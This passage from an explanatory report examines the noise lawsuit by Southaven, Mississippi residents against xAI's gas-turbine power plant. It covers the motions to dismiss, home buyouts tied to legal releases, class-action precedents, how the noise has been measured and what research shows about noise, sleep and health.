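Judge Debra Brown is hearing both the noise case and the NAACP's suit over air permits. She refused to dismiss the NAACP's suit, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports, but that ruling does little to help the noise plaintiffs. A claim of negligence per se succeeds only if the law the defendant broke is meant to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered, and the Clean Air Act's permit rules are meant to prevent air pollution.

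### The attempts to dismiss it

In July, SpaceX asked to be dropped from the case. It argued that it neither owns nor operates the plant, that a parent company is not responsible for what its subsidiaries do, and that a Mississippi court had no jurisdiction over it, according to MLex's *SpaceX argues it doesn't belong in Mississippi lawsuit over noise* (2026).

The plaintiffs almost certainly dropped SpaceX from the case in August. They filed a notice of voluntary dismissal on 17 August, and on 31 August the court denied SpaceX's motion as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. Bot Mutiny could not tell from these docket entries which party the notice covered, but a motion to leave a case becomes moot when the party that made it has already left, and a summary of the plaintiffs' next filing names only xAI and MZX Tech as defendants. The change probably does the residents little harm,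 because a plaintiff who drops a defendant this early can usually sue it again, and the two remaining defendants include the plant's owner.

xAI and MZX Tech have their own motion to dismiss. They called the claims "flawed legal theories" that do not justify *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. The plaintiffs answered on 31 August. They dismissed the defendants' points about jobs, AI and national security as "a sideshow" to a case about people's right to live peacefully at home, as quoted in MLex's *Mississippi residents' defends US claims over xAI data center plant* (2026).

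The motion may not cover private nuisance, the claim that matters most to a homeowner. Law360 reported that the companies were attacking "several claims", and MLex listed those in dispute as public nuisance, negligence and emotional distress. Neither mentioned private nuisance. Bot Mutiny, however, described a request to dismiss the whole case. If the narrower description is right, the companies could still face the private nuisance claim even if the court granted their motion in full.

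Judge Brown had not ruled on the motion by 29 October. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A ruling for the residents would therefore let them go on to collect evidence, but they would still have to prove the plant's noise is unreasonable.

### What the owner keeps in an ordinary sale

Selling a house does not normally end the seller's claim for noise already suffered. The deed transfers the land, but the right to compensation for harm such as lost sleep stays with the person who suffered it, unless they give it up or assign it.

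Ostergaard, Wade and Wade's *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a noise suit against Microsoft over a data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, proposes a class of owner-occupants and renters who lived within 1.5 miles at any time within the legal time limit for suing. That definition would still include a family that sold its home and moved to another state. The proposed *Haley* class consists of affected residents of Southaven and Horn Lake. If Judge Brown adopts a definition similar to the Wisconsin one, a Colonial Hills owner who sold to an ordinary buyer could move away and still collect a share.

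A seller who moves away loses the chance to get an injunction, with or without a release, because courts do not usually order a company to be quieter for the benefit of someone who lives elsewhere. By signing the release, the seller also gives up claims for money.

An owner who sold without a release could also wait to sue. Mississippi generally allows three years to bring claims like these, so the earliest, from August 2025, would not expire until August 2028. By then the owner might know whether the judge had dismissed the suit or approved the class.

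### How courts put a price on noise

American courts, including Mississippi's, generally distinguish between temporary and permanent nuisances when they calculate damages.

For a temporary nuisance, an owner can recover the loss in the home's rental or use value while the nuisance lasted. Suppose a house would rent for $1,500 a month without the noise, and the noise makes living there worth 20% less. Over the 14 months from August 2025 to October 2026, the loss comes to $4,200. A jury can add something for each resident's annoyance and discomfort, but that amount is much harder to predict because these have no market price.

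For a permanent nuisance, the usual measure of damages is the fall in the property's market value. If the plant has permanently reduced the value of a $180,000 house by 10%, the owner has lost $18,000. The percentages in both examples are illustrations, and the plaintiffs would need expert evidence to establish the actual figures.

It is hard to classify the Southaven plant as a temporary or permanent nuisance. The temporary turbines are due to be gone by July 2027, so xAI could argue that any nuisance is temporary. The 41 permanent turbines will stay, but nobody can yet measure how loud they will be. The plaintiffs have asked for both lost property value and an order to reduce the noise. A court would be reluctant to grant both in full, because much of the lost value should come back if the order worked.

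What the seller gives up by signing the release also depends on the purchase price. Suppose the $180,000 house is worth $162,000 now that buyers can hear the turbines. If MZX Tech pays $180,000, the seller recovers the lost value and gives up only the claim for past disturbance. If it pays $162,000, the seller also gives up a claim for the $18,000 in lost value. Either price could fairly be called market value, so an owner needs to know whether the appraiser valued the house with the plant next door or without it.

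Few owners could afford to pursue sums like these alone, because acoustic experts and appraisers can easily cost more than a single household's claim. Mississippi's state courts have long had no procedure for class actions, so the federal class action is the main way to spread those costs. A claim that might be worth $10,000 in a successful class action could be worth almost nothing if Judge Brown refuses to approve the class. An owner who takes the company's money now avoids that risk.

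### What a release could cover

The wording of the unpublished release could make a large difference:

| Wording of the release | Past noise | Past air pollution | Illness that appears later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about noise and vibration up to the sale | Given up | Kept | Kept, unless noise caused it |
| All claims about the plant up to the sale | Given up | Given up | Probably given up |
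| All claims of any kind against xAI and its affiliates, known or unknown | Given up | Given up | Given up, if a court enforces it |

The September letter describes a release of claims related to the noise suit, which is closest to the first row, but "related to" can be read broadly. The suit's five claims concern noise and vibration. But Weitz & Luxenberg, another of the plaintiffs' law firms, describes the case as being for residents affected by noise, vibration and pollution in *xAI Lawsuit Filed Over Southaven, MS Data Center Power Plant Noise Pollution* (2026). A lawyer for the company could cite that description to argue that claims about air pollution are also related to the suit. A seller who wants to keep those claims should ask for a sentence in the contract that excludes them from the release.

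Residents of southern Memphis are already pursuing such claims. In a separate class action filed in Tennessee on 23 September, they say that xAI's data centers and the gas plant serving them have left dust and ash on their property, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Memphis Area Data Center Nuisance, Environmental Harm and Injuries Litigation*. That case does not cover Southaven, but a Southaven owner who found the same dust could consider a similar suit unless they had signed a broad release.

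The hardest problem for a seller is illness that appears after the sale. In *Leaf River Forest Products v. Ferguson* (1995), the Mississippi Supreme Court overturned an award to people who feared illness from dioxin that a pulp mill had put into a river, because they had not proved that they were exposed to it. In *Paz v. Brush Engineered Materials* (2007), the same court held that people who had been exposed to a toxic metal but were not yet ill could not sue for the cost of medical check-ups. A healthy homeowner who worries about the turbines' exhaust therefore has almost no grounds to sue today. If that person develops a lung disease in ten years, the time limit for suing generally starts when they discover the disease, or reasonably should have. A release that covers unknown injuries would end that claim before the seller could know whether it existed or what it was worth.

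Mississippi courts generally enforce settlements unless there was fraud, mistake or overreaching, meaning that one side took unfair advantage of the other. They are stricter about agreements that excuse future carelessness. In *Turnbough v. Ladner* (1999), the state supreme court refused to enforce a release signed by a scuba student who later suffered decompression sickness, because it did not specifically cover the kind of negligence he alleged. If a seller's illness came from fumes breathed before the sale, the company could argue that *Turnbough* does not apply because the release covered past conduct. The case would help more if a seller moved a few streets away and still heard the turbines, and the company claimed that the release also covered noise at the new address.

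A release also binds only the people who sign it or whose authorized representative signs for them. A landlord cannot release a tenant's claim for lost sleep. In Mississippi, parents generally need a court's approval to settle a child's claim, so children may keep their claims even if both parents sign. MZX Tech could require every adult in the household to sign and ask a court to approve the children's settlements. Or it could accept the risk, since a child's claim for annoyance is unlikely to be large.

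### When a company may settle with possible class members

Once a judge has approved a class, the defendant needs the court's permission to settle the class's claims, and Rule 23(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the judge to check that the deal is fair. Until then, the plaintiffs' lawyers do not represent everyone in the proposed class, and the rule leaves each owner free to settle separately with the defendant. The lack of court review that the plaintiffs' lawyers have pointed out is therefore normal at this stage and does not make the releases invalid.

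Rule 23(d) also lets the judge control how the parties deal with possible class members. The leading case is *Gulf Oil Co. v. Bernard* (1981). Gulf had agreed with the federal government to offer back pay to 643 workers at a Texas refinery in return for releases of their discrimination claims. When a group of workers filed a class action, the trial judge barred the parties and their lawyers from discussing the case with possible class members without his permission, but let Gulf continue the back-pay offers. The order mainly silenced lawyers who wanted to advise workers against signing.

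The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the order. It held that a judge who restricts communications needs "a clear record and specific findings" showing why the restriction is necessary, and should limit speech as little as possible. Under this standard, Judge Brown could not ban the home offers merely because they might shrink the class. She would also need such a record and findings to stop the plaintiffs' lawyers or the coalition from telling owners what they would lose by signing, although professional rules limit how lawyers may look for clients.

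Later cases from federal courts in the Fifth Circuit, which includes Mississippi, show what can justify a restriction. In *Hampton Hardware v. Cotter & Co.* (1994), a hardware wholesaler sent letters discouraging the stores it supplied from taking part in a class action against it. A federal judge in Texas found the letters improper and ordered the company to stop writing to the stores about the case. The stores depended on the wholesaler for their stock, which made its letters harder to ignore.

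The closest comparison to the Southaven offers comes from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. While class actions over the spill were pending, a claims facility funded by BP offered money to people along the Gulf Coast, often in return for a release. In February 2011 Judge Carl Barbier let the payments continue but ordered the facility to stop calling itself neutral or fully independent of BP. It also had to tell people that they could consult a lawyer before signing and that they could pursue their claims in court instead.

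Judges have sometimes gone further and cancelled releases. In *County of Santa Clara v. Astra USA* (2010), a federal judge in California set aside releases that a drug company had obtained from health-care providers without properly telling them about a pending class action. That decision does not bind a court in Mississippi, but Judge Brown could find its reasoning persuasive.

### How the standards apply in Southaven

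MZX Tech has a good defence on the evidence so far. Its letter mentioned the lawsuit, so recipients could see that the offer was connected to it. The owners do not work for xAI or rely on it for supplies, and nobody has reported a threat or a short deadline. Selling a house also involves more paperwork than cashing a back-pay cheque, which gives a seller more time to find a lawyer. The local news has covered the dispute for months, so anyone in Colonial Hills who receives an offer probably knows that some of the neighbours are suing.

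xAI's control over the noise probably doesn't amount to legal coercion by itself, though the residents could argue that it puts pressure on owners. The noise began more than a year before the offers, and there is no evidence that xAI ran the plant more loudly to get signatures. The residents would have a much stronger case if an agent had told an owner that the noise would get worse for anyone who refused to sell.

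The plaintiffs might do better to focus on the door-to-door conversations. In one, a realtor gave a resident the figures 418 and 18. The conversation would be ordinary sales talk if those figures were true, but if they were false, the plaintiffs could argue that the company's side had misled possible class members, and the recording would be the kind of specific evidence *Gulf Oil* requires.

The court would also consider what owners learned before they signed. A careful company would tell them which claims the release covered, that the judge had not yet ruled on the suit, and that they could speak to the plaintiffs' lawyers or a lawyer of their own. If the contracts or the agents left this out, Judge Brown could order MZX Tech to disclose it in future sales, much as Judge Barbier did with BP. She would be more likely to do that than to stop the sales, since some owners want to sell.

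Cancelling releases already signed would be more complicated. A person who wants to undo a settlement generally has to return what they received for it. The workers in *Gulf Oil* received back pay for their releases, but a Southaven seller receives a single price for a house and a release together. Unless the contract divides that price, nobody can say how much of a $180,000 payment was for the house. A judge could cancel the release and leave the sale in place, but the company would then argue that it had overpaid and should get some of its money back. That argument would be harder to make if the company had paid no more than the house's market value, because it would struggle to show that it had paid anything for the release.

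No report up to early November says that anyone has asked Judge Brown to intervene. The plaintiffs' lawyers would need copies of the contracts and testimony from owners about what the agents told them. People who have already sold have little reason to provide these, particularly if their contracts contain a confidentiality clause.

### What 418 releases would do to the class

The average household in Southaven has roughly 2.7 people, according to Census Bureau estimates. At that size, 418 homes would hold about 1,130 residents, or a little over 11% of a class of 10,000. The plaintiffs expect a larger class, which would make that share smaller.

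The releases would remove 11% of the class only if every resident gave up a claim. If only one owner per house signed and nobody else's claim were affected, 418 releases would remove about 4%. The actual share would depend on how many of the homes have two owners, children or tenants. The buyout has also barely begun. The seven homes that The Daily Memphian counted by 1 November would hold about 19 people, or 0.2% of the class.

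Losing 1,130 members would not make the class too small. A class must have so many members that bringing them all into court individually would be impractical. The Fifth Circuit said in *Mullen v. Treasure Chest Casino* (1999) that a class of more than 40 should usually be presumed to meet this test. If MZX Tech bought every home on the realtor's list, more than 8,000 members would remain.

The effect on the money at stake could be much larger, because the people nearest to the plant probably have the strongest claims. If each resident of the 418 homes has suffered five times as much harm as the average person in the rest of the class, those homes would account for about 39% of the total damages, with only 11% of the people. Without those residents, the plaintiffs' lawyers would have less to win but would still have to pay for the same experts. They would also lose some of their most sympathetic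 claimants, although a seller who has signed a release can still testify about the noise.

Clearing the nearest streets might help xAI even if the suit continued. Fewer people would live where the turbines are loudest, so any future damages would be smaller, and a judge might see less need for a strict injunction. xAI could also point to the purchases as a sign that it had tried to treat its neighbours reasonably. The residents could not easily use the same offers to prove that xAI is liable, because federal evidence rules generally bar using a settlement offer for that purpose.

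Releases are still a smaller threat to the class than the differences between its members. In *Steering Committee v. Exxon Mobil Corp.* (2006), the Fifth Circuit upheld a judge's refusal to approve a class of people affected by smoke from a fire at a chemical plant in Baton Rouge. Their exposure, symptoms and losses varied too much for a single trial to decide their claims fairly. xAI can argue that a house half a mile from the turbines has little in common with one two miles away, where traffic may drown out the hum. Buying the nearest homes could help the plaintiffs slightly here by making the remaining class members more alike, but those members would also be the least likely to win much.

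The plaintiffs have a helpful precedent too. After Hurricane Katrina, oil from a Murphy Oil refinery flooded a neighbourhood near New Orleans. Murphy began settling with homeowners individually, but in 2006 Judge Eldon Fallon approved a class anyway in *Turner v. Murphy Oil USA*. The case ended in a settlement of about $330 million, which included an offer to buy the homes on the streets closest to the refinery. Homeowners who had not settled early got that offer as part of a deal that their own lawyers had negotiated and a judge had reviewed. The Southaven residents have a harder case to prove, because oil is easier to trace and measure than noise.

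## Whether the plant's noise is a harm

Mayor Darren Musselwhite says city monitors found no breach of Southaven's 70-decibel ordinance. Jason Haley, a plaintiff in the noise suit, has measured levels from the 40s to the mid-50s at his home. Those readings are also within the limit, but noise well below 70 decibels can still keep people awake, especially if it goes on all night.

### How decibels work

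An increase of 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, and most people hear it as about twice as loud. A sound of 70 decibels therefore has 100 times the energy of a sound of 50 decibels and seems roughly four times as loud. An increase of 3 decibels doubles the energy, but people only just notice the difference.

The noise level therefore rises more slowly than the number of turbines. If all the turbines were identical and equally far away, going from 27 in December 2025 to 69 in July 2026 would have added about 4 decibels.

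A reading also depends on the meter's settings. Most noise rules use dBA, which gives less weight to low-pitched sound because the ear is less sensitive to it. The dBC setting includes much more of that sound, so a deep rumble can read 15 or 20 decibels higher in dBC than in dBA. A meter can also report either the loudest instant or an average over an hour or a night. Without these details, a reading is hard to compare with another reading or a legal limit.

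### What people have measured

Almost every measurement in Southaven lacks those details:

| Who measured | Place and date | Instrument | Weighting and averaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City monitors | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No breach of 70 decibels, according to the mayor |
| Mayor Musselwhite | West-end neighbourhood, by January 2026 | Digital decibel meter | Unknown | Often "unacceptable", no figures given |
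| Jason Haley | His home, half a mile from the turbines, by January 2026 | Decibel meter | Unknown | 40s to mid-50s |
| Jason Haley | Place unknown, by September 2026 | Sound level meter | Unknown | 70s on several occasions |
| Roland, Woolworth & Associates | Various distances, report dated March 2026 | Unknown | Low-frequency noise, other details unknown | 4 to 16 times as loud as a quiet suburb |

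WBHM (2026), an Alabama public radio station, reported Haley's higher readings and compared them to the volume of a vacuum cleaner. They are hard to reconcile with the readings he described to the Mississippi Free Press in January. The added turbines would explain about 4 decibels of the increase, or 6 if only 18 turbines were running when he took the first readings. The rest could come from standing closer to the plant, the wind, a different meter setting or catching short peaks. Haley told WBHM that the volume and pitch change from day to day.

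If he measured levels in the 70s at his house, in dBA and over a reasonable period, the plant's noise was at or above the limit the mayor cites. If he used dBC, the same readings could correspond to the 50s in dBA, which would be consistent with his January figures. I would give more weight to the January figures because their location is known and they are lower than a campaigner might have wanted.

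The city's claim is harder to assess because it is unclear whether the 70-decibel limit applies at the plant's fence or at a neighbour's house, or whether it is lower at night. City officials also told Haley they could not act on the noise, which is odd if the ordinance covers the plant. *Pops, whines, and roars* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the Safe and Sound Coalition has requested public records on exemptions from the ordinance.

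Musselwhite's own readings are consistent with his claim about the ordinance. He called the levels "unacceptable" without saying they were illegal, so he evidently thinks noise can comply with the city's limit and still be too loud for the people living next to it. When a reporter recorded a loud hum half a mile from the plant at 7 p.m. on 12 November 2025, the mayor attributed it mostly to construction, according to Mississippi Today's *Southaven residents fear pollution, complain of noise*. Construction could explain the hum that evening, but it is a poor explanation for a sound residents have heard through the night for more than a year.

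Roland, Woolworth & Associates conducted the only known survey by acoustics specialists. Scientific American reported the survey's finding that low-frequency noise from the plant "could be" 4 to 16 times as loud as the background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. The wording suggests an estimate or a model at least as much as measurements. The multiples could refer to sound energy, which would put the noise 6 to 12 decibels above the background, or to loudness as people hear it, which by the usual rule of thumb would put it 20 to 40 decibels above. With a background of 40 decibels, the noise would be 46 to 52 decibels under the first interpretation, close to Haley's January figures, and 60 to 80 under the second.

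xAI has not published a sound study of its own. The coalition has asked the company to release verified field measurements, according to *Neighbours accuse xAI of trading community wellbeing for AI power* (2026). Other developers do publish such work. For a proposed data center in Kentucky, the consultancy ERM wrote the *Raylan Data Center Noise Assessment Summary Report* (2026), which compares the expected noise with a federal guideline and assesses low frequencies separately.

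A good survey also takes longer than a few visits with a meter. In *Great Oaks Sound Monitoring*, Nelson (2025) studied a Virginia neighbourhood near data centers and concluded that a single spot reading could not separate the data centers' noise from traffic. Most of what he recorded looked like traffic, loud by day and quiet at night. But his longer recordings picked up a strong low note, at 90 hertz (vibrations per second), from about 3 to 7 a.m. Someone who measured only in the afternoon would have missed it. Taylor Logsdon's worst hours in Southaven are also in the middle of the night, so she would learn very little from a daytime check by the city.

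### Day-night averages and the federal benchmarks

American agencies usually judge community noise by the *day-night average sound level*. It averages sound energy over 24 hours, after adding 10 decibels to sound levels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. because noise disturbs people more at night.

Take a plant that produces a constant 50 dBA at someone's house. The 15 daytime hours count as 50 and the nine night hours count as 60. Converted to energy, 50 decibels is 10^5 units and 60 decibels is 10^6, so the average is:

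(15 × 100,000 + 9 × 1,000,000) ÷ 24 = 437,500 units

Converting back gives 10 × log₁₀(437,500), or about 56.4 decibels. The night hours account for 86% of the total but little more than a third of the day. For any constant sound, the day-night level is 6.4 decibels higher than the meter reading.

| Constant level at the house | Day-night level |
|---|---|
| 45 dBA | 51.4 |
| 50 dBA | 56.4 |
| 55 dBA | 61.4 |
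| 70 dBA | 76.4 |

In 1974 the EPA concluded that keeping outdoor noise to a day-night level of 55 decibels would protect people from annoyance and interference with daily activities, with a margin of safety. This measure adds 10 decibels to nighttime sound, so a constant sound reaches 55 at 48.6 dBA, which is within the range Haley measured in January. The EPA did not consider cost or feasibility, and it never made the figure a legal limit.

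The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally considers housing compatible with an airport where the day-night level is below 65. A constant sound reaches that level at 58.6 dBA, a little above Haley's January maximum. A rocket-noise memo on the FAA's website describes the day-night level as suitable for continuous sources such as traffic, so it also suits a power plant. The threshold of 65 is less suitable because it is partly a compromise between aviation and its neighbours, and the agency's later research suggests that it allows a lot of annoyance.

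By either benchmark, 70 decibels is a very permissive limit for a machine that runs all night. It allows a day-night level of 76.4 decibels, which is more than 130 times the energy of the EPA's 55. The EPA also used 70 decibels in 1974, but as a 24-hour average to protect people from hearing loss, and noise can ruin sleep without damaging hearing.

### Why a quiet rumble can be hard to live with

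The residents' complaint describes squealing, rumbling and humming, which affect people differently, but a dBA reading combines them into one number. WPLN News pointed out that a harp and a leaf blower can both measure 80 decibels.

The dBA scale subtracts about 26 decibels from a sound at 63 hertz and about 16 from one at 125 hertz. This is reasonable for comparing how loud ordinary sounds seem, but it works badly for a rumble in a bedroom. Walls and windows block high-pitched sound much better than low-pitched sound, so a house can remove most of the hiss and whine from outside noise and leave the rumble, with little other sound to cover it. A resident may not get much relief indoors even though the readings are lower there.

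Low-pitched sounds also become intrusive with only a small increase in level once people can hear them. A 1,000-hertz sound must rise by about 10 decibels to seem twice as loud, but a very low-frequency sound needs a much smaller increase. Two neighbours with slightly different hearing, or the same person on two nights, can therefore experience nearly the same level very differently.

A pure tone concentrates its energy in a narrow band, so people can hear it over background noise that would hide a broader sound of the same strength, and they find it hard to ignore. The EPA's 1974 method for predicting complaints added 5 decibels for a noticeable tone, 5 if the neighbours had no previous experience of the noise and 5 for an ordinary suburb away from industry. Together, these adjustments raise the rating of a constant 50 dBA from 56.4 to 71.4. They predict how a community will react and do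 not measure injury, but they help explain why people in Colonial Hills complain about levels that would be unremarkable beside a busy road.

Jamie Banks, president of the advocacy group Quiet Communities, told WPLN News that dBA is "just not sufficient" for judging the effect of noise on a community. She is right about sound people can hear. The evidence that inaudible sound harms the body is much weaker. In a 2023 experiment, Nathaniel Marshall and colleagues exposed 37 noise-sensitive adults to 72 hours of simulated wind-turbine infrasound, which is too low to hear, without telling them when it was on. It did not worsen their sleep or symptoms. The "pressure" Haley describes feeling in his house is more likely to come from audible rumble or vibration than from infrasound.

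### Sleep, annoyance and heart disease

In their complaint, residents blame the plant for anxiety, irritability and ringing in the ears as well as lost sleep, according to the Mississippi Free Press' *Southaven residents sue xAI, alleging near-constant noise from gas turbines*. Nobody has published a health study of the neighbourhood, so the main evidence for judging these reports is research on traffic and aircraft noise.

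The evidence that noise does harm is strongest for sleep. Mathias Basner, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told WPLN News about laboratory experiments in which he played noise to sleeping people wired to electrodes. They woke briefly, and their heart rate and blood pressure rose, but in the morning they did not remember waking. In a 2018 review for the World Health Organization, Basner and Sarah McGuire pooled sleep-monitoring studies and found that each 10-decibel rise in the peak noise level indoors increased the odds of waking by about 35%.

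They also pooled surveys of people living with different amounts of night noise. Each extra 10 decibels roughly doubled the odds that people said road or aircraft noise highly disturbed their sleep, and tripled them for rail. The effect was much smaller and less certain when the survey questions did not mention noise. People who resent a noise may blame it for bad nights they would have had anyway, and this could be happening to some extent in Southaven, where the plaintiffs are also campaigners. The experiments do not have this problem, because they measured sleepers' heart rates, which do not depend on what people think of the noise.

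Annoyance is more common than illness and easier to measure. For a survey published in 2021, the FAA questioned more than 10,000 people near 20 American airports. Around a third of people exposed to a day-night level of 55 decibels were highly annoyed by aircraft noise, as were about two thirds of those exposed to 65. A constant 50 dBA is equivalent to a day-night level slightly above 55. The survey shows that a level below 65 is a poor reason to dismiss complaints, though it doesn't show that a third of Colonial Hills is highly annoyed, because aircraft make a different kind of noise.

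There is less research on industrial noise. In a 2004 paper, Henk Miedema and Henk Vos analyzed annoyance around 11 industrial sites in the Netherlands. They found that railway shunting yards caused more annoyance than other industry at the same average noise level, possibly because they also shake the ground, and that a factory that ran for only part of the year caused less. Residents near the Southaven plant report vibration, and its turbines run all year, so it resembles the more annoying sites in both respects.

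The best evidence on noise and heart disease concerns road traffic. In another 2018 review for the WHO, Elise van Kempen and colleagues combined seven studies that followed people over time or compared patients with healthy people. Each 10-decibel increase in average road noise was associated with an 8% higher risk (uncertainty range 1% to 15%) of developing ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the heart. They estimated that the risk starts to rise at about 53 decibels. The estimate for aircraft noise was similar, at 9%, but it came from studies that compared whole areas instead of individuals, which is much weaker evidence.

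The risks to any one person are small. An average of 56.4 decibels is 3.4 above the starting point, which implies an increase in risk of about 3%. If 100 people in 1,000 would otherwise develop the disease, about 103 would with the noise. Small increases still matter across a continent, and the European Union's environment agency attributes more than 60,000 premature deaths a year to transport noise, according to WPLN News. In a neighbourhood of a few thousand people, nobody could identify the additional cases.

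### What the WHO recommends

The WHO used these reviews for its *Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region* (2018). It set separate values for each source, measured outdoors and averaged over a year:

| Source | Day, evening and night combined | Night only |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 53 | 45 |
| Railways | 54 | 44 |
| Aircraft | 45 | 40 |
| Wind turbines | 45 (weaker recommendation) | None |
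| Industry | None | None |

The combined measure adds 5 decibels to evening noise and 10 to night noise. For a constant sound, it equals the American measure to one decimal place, so 50 dBA again becomes 56.4. That is above every combined value in the table, and 50 is above every night value.

The WHO's 2018 noise guidelines set no limit for industrial noise, so the plant cannot exceed one. They left the WHO's 1999 guidance in place for sources they did not cover. That guidance recommends no more than 30 dBA of continuous noise in a bedroom, or about 45 dBA outside if the window is open, and less if the noise contains a lot of low frequencies. A constant 50 dBA outside would therefore be too loud for someone who sleeps with a window open. With the windows shut, an ordinary house might bring the noise below 30 dBA, although it would reduce the low-frequency rumble by less than the overall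 level.

I am fairly confident that the transport research's findings on annoyance apply to turbines, since both the tone and the lack of any break should make a plant more annoying than a road at the same average level. The evidence on waking is harder to apply, because passing trucks and aircraft wake people with sudden peaks, which a steady hum lacks. Some people sleep better with a fan running, and Haley runs box fans to cover the plant's noise. But the plant is not perfectly steady. Neighbours describe pops and bursts of whining, according to Belanger, and a changing sound is much harder to get used to.

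A 2003 Swedish laboratory study by Kerstin Persson Waye and colleagues also provides some direct evidence on low-frequency noise. The 12 men in the study took longer to fall asleep with low-frequency noise at 40 dBA than on quiet nights, and their normal rise in the stress hormone cortisol after waking was weaker. A laboratory study of 12 men is limited evidence, but 40 dBA is at the bottom of Haley's range.

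The heart findings are the least certain to apply to the plant. They come from decades of exposure to road noise, and the temporary turbines will have run for less than two years. The permanent plant could matter more if it turns out to be loud. Basner warned against waiting for new studies before acting: "You basically have to translate the research we already have." That is sensible advice for a regulator deciding how much noise to allow, but a court would need more evidence to decide whether the plant caused one person's illness.

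### The $7 million wall and the $12.8 million plan

Musselwhite said that the $7 million wall on the plant's east side had lowered the noise, but Haley said it had not. *Neighbours accuse xAI* reported that one resident called it the "Temu sound wall", after the discount shopping site. Nobody has published noise readings from before and after the wall went up, which would have settled the question.

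The neighbourhood may have become louder even if the wall reduced the noise slightly, because xAI kept adding turbines. The increase from 27 turbines to 69 would have cancelled out a 4-decibel reduction.

A wall also has little effect on noise for anyone who can see over it. Desoto County News reported that Haley's house stands on raised ground. Krystal Polk lives across from the north end, where there was no wall in early 2026. Even behind a wall, people hear sound that bends over the top, and low-pitched sound bends more than high-pitched sound because its waves are longer. If the route over the wall is one metre longer than the straight line to the house, a standard engineering formula predicts that the wall will cut a 1,000-hertz whine by about 21 decibels but a 60-hertz rumble by only about 10. If the wall just reaches the line of sight, the predicted reduction is about 5 decibels for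 both.

The earth berm in the $12.8 million plan would block sound much as a wall does. The evergreens would mostly improve the view, since only a deep belt of dense planting reduces noise noticeably. The mayor predicted an improvement but gave no figure in decibels, and no measurements of the berm's effect are public.

In December the city announced a much bigger barrier. xAI plans to build a wall up to 64 feet high around the plant, according to *xAI construirá un muro de 64 pies alrededor de su planta* (Cardozo, 2026). Engineers were still working on the design, which has to withstand strong winds. Cardozo reported that construction would start in late January 2027 and that the wall would be in use by the end of that month. At least one of those dates is probably wrong, because a 64-foot wall around a power plant would take more than a week to build.

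The added height should help, particularly for houses on higher ground. But after the owner of a bitcoin-mining site in Texas extended a 24-foot wall to 2,000 feet and replaced most of the site's cooling fans, residents told the Texas Tribune that the changes had done little to muffle the noise.

Switching turbines off is more reliable. xAI has begun to connect to the public grid, so the number of turbines running was due to fall from 45 on 30 November to 21 that week and 12 by the end of December, according to the Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall* and Cardozo. If the turbines are equally loud, going from 45 to 12 would lower the noise level by about 5.7 decibels. Neighbours should clearly notice the drop, but the noise would still seem more than half as loud as before. The benefit would be larger if xAI switched off the turbines closest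 to the houses first.

Officials say the permanent turbines will be enclosed and quieter, but residents have no way to hold the company to that without a promised decibel level at the nearest homes. Haley told WPLN News that someone had assured him, in November as he recalled, that the noise would improve within a week, but by August it had not.

### Why neither the ordinance nor a health guideline decides the case

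A city can fine a company for exceeding the noise limit in its ordinance. Whether the noise is also unreasonable enough to be a private nuisance depends on how loud it is, when it happens, how long it lasts, what the neighbourhood is like and how easily the company could reduce it. Complying with the ordinance helps xAI's case because it suggests that the city considered this much noise tolerable. But it isn't conclusive, because a city may have written its limit for parties and lawnmowers without considering a power plant that runs through the night.

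Noise limits vary so much from place to place that meeting or breaking one of them proves little about harm. Divide County, North Dakota, limits data centers to 50 dBA by day and 45 at night, the strictest ordinance that the AI Now Institute, a research group, has found. The Texas residents measured their noise just below a state limit of 85. An ordinance text from the University of Tennessee's MTAS, which advises cities, forbids noise more than 15 decibels above the local background at night. If the background in Colonial Hills is 38 decibels, that rule would prohibit anything over 53. Haley's highest January readings would then be illegal in Tennessee cities with that rule, but well within a limit of 70 in Southaven.

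Exceeding a health guideline does not prove a nuisance either. The EPA and the WHO chose levels to protect whole populations, and the EPA added a margin of safety. Around 1980 the EPA estimated that close to 100 million Americans lived with traffic noise above 55 decibels, and most of them could not have won a lawsuit. Exceeding a guideline also does not identify the source of the noise, so the plaintiffs would have to separate the turbines' noise from that of traffic, trains and construction. They would then have to show that the interference was unreasonable in their own homes.

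A judge or jury could rely on more than decibel readings. In *Class actions targeting data center operations near residential neighborhoods* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker notes that plaintiffs in such cases use companies' public statements and the gap between promised and actual effects. The mayor's word "unacceptable" and the first wall's disappointing results would help the Southaven residents. xAI could answer that it behaved reasonably because it kept trying to reduce the noise, with a wall, a berm and then a larger wall.

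On the present evidence, I think the plaintiffs' case for annoyance and disturbed sleep is fairly strong for the closest houses and much weaker a mile or two away, while their case for lasting illness is weak everywhere. Better measurements could change these conclusions. If the suit survives the motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand any sound studies xAI has. The December shutdowns are also a good chance to measure how much noise the plant adds, because a meter left running in a Colonial Hills bedroom would record how much the night noise falls as the turbines go off.

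## Whether the price is fair

News reports have not given any of MZX Tech's offers in dollars, so it is hard to assess the complaints of owners who told The Daily Memphian they felt "lowballed". The Guardian and Bot Mutiny both reported an average of about $180,000 for a local house, but that is only a rough guide to what the company might be paying.

An offer at market value could still leave an owner worse off, because the plant may already have lowered that value and the owner would have to buy another home.

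### What houses in Colonial Hills are worth

The market value of a single house can be quite uncertain. Zillow's *8313 Dottley Dr, Southaven, MS 38671* describes a three-bedroom, 1,151-square-foot house in Colonial Hills, built in 1964. It went on the market for $185,000 in January 2025, six months before MZX Tech bought the plant site, and sold that March for an undisclosed price. In April 2026, when the plant had dozens of turbines, the house was for sale again at $170,000, 8.1% below the 2025 asking price. Zillow estimated its value at $185,200, with a range of $167,000 to $206,000.

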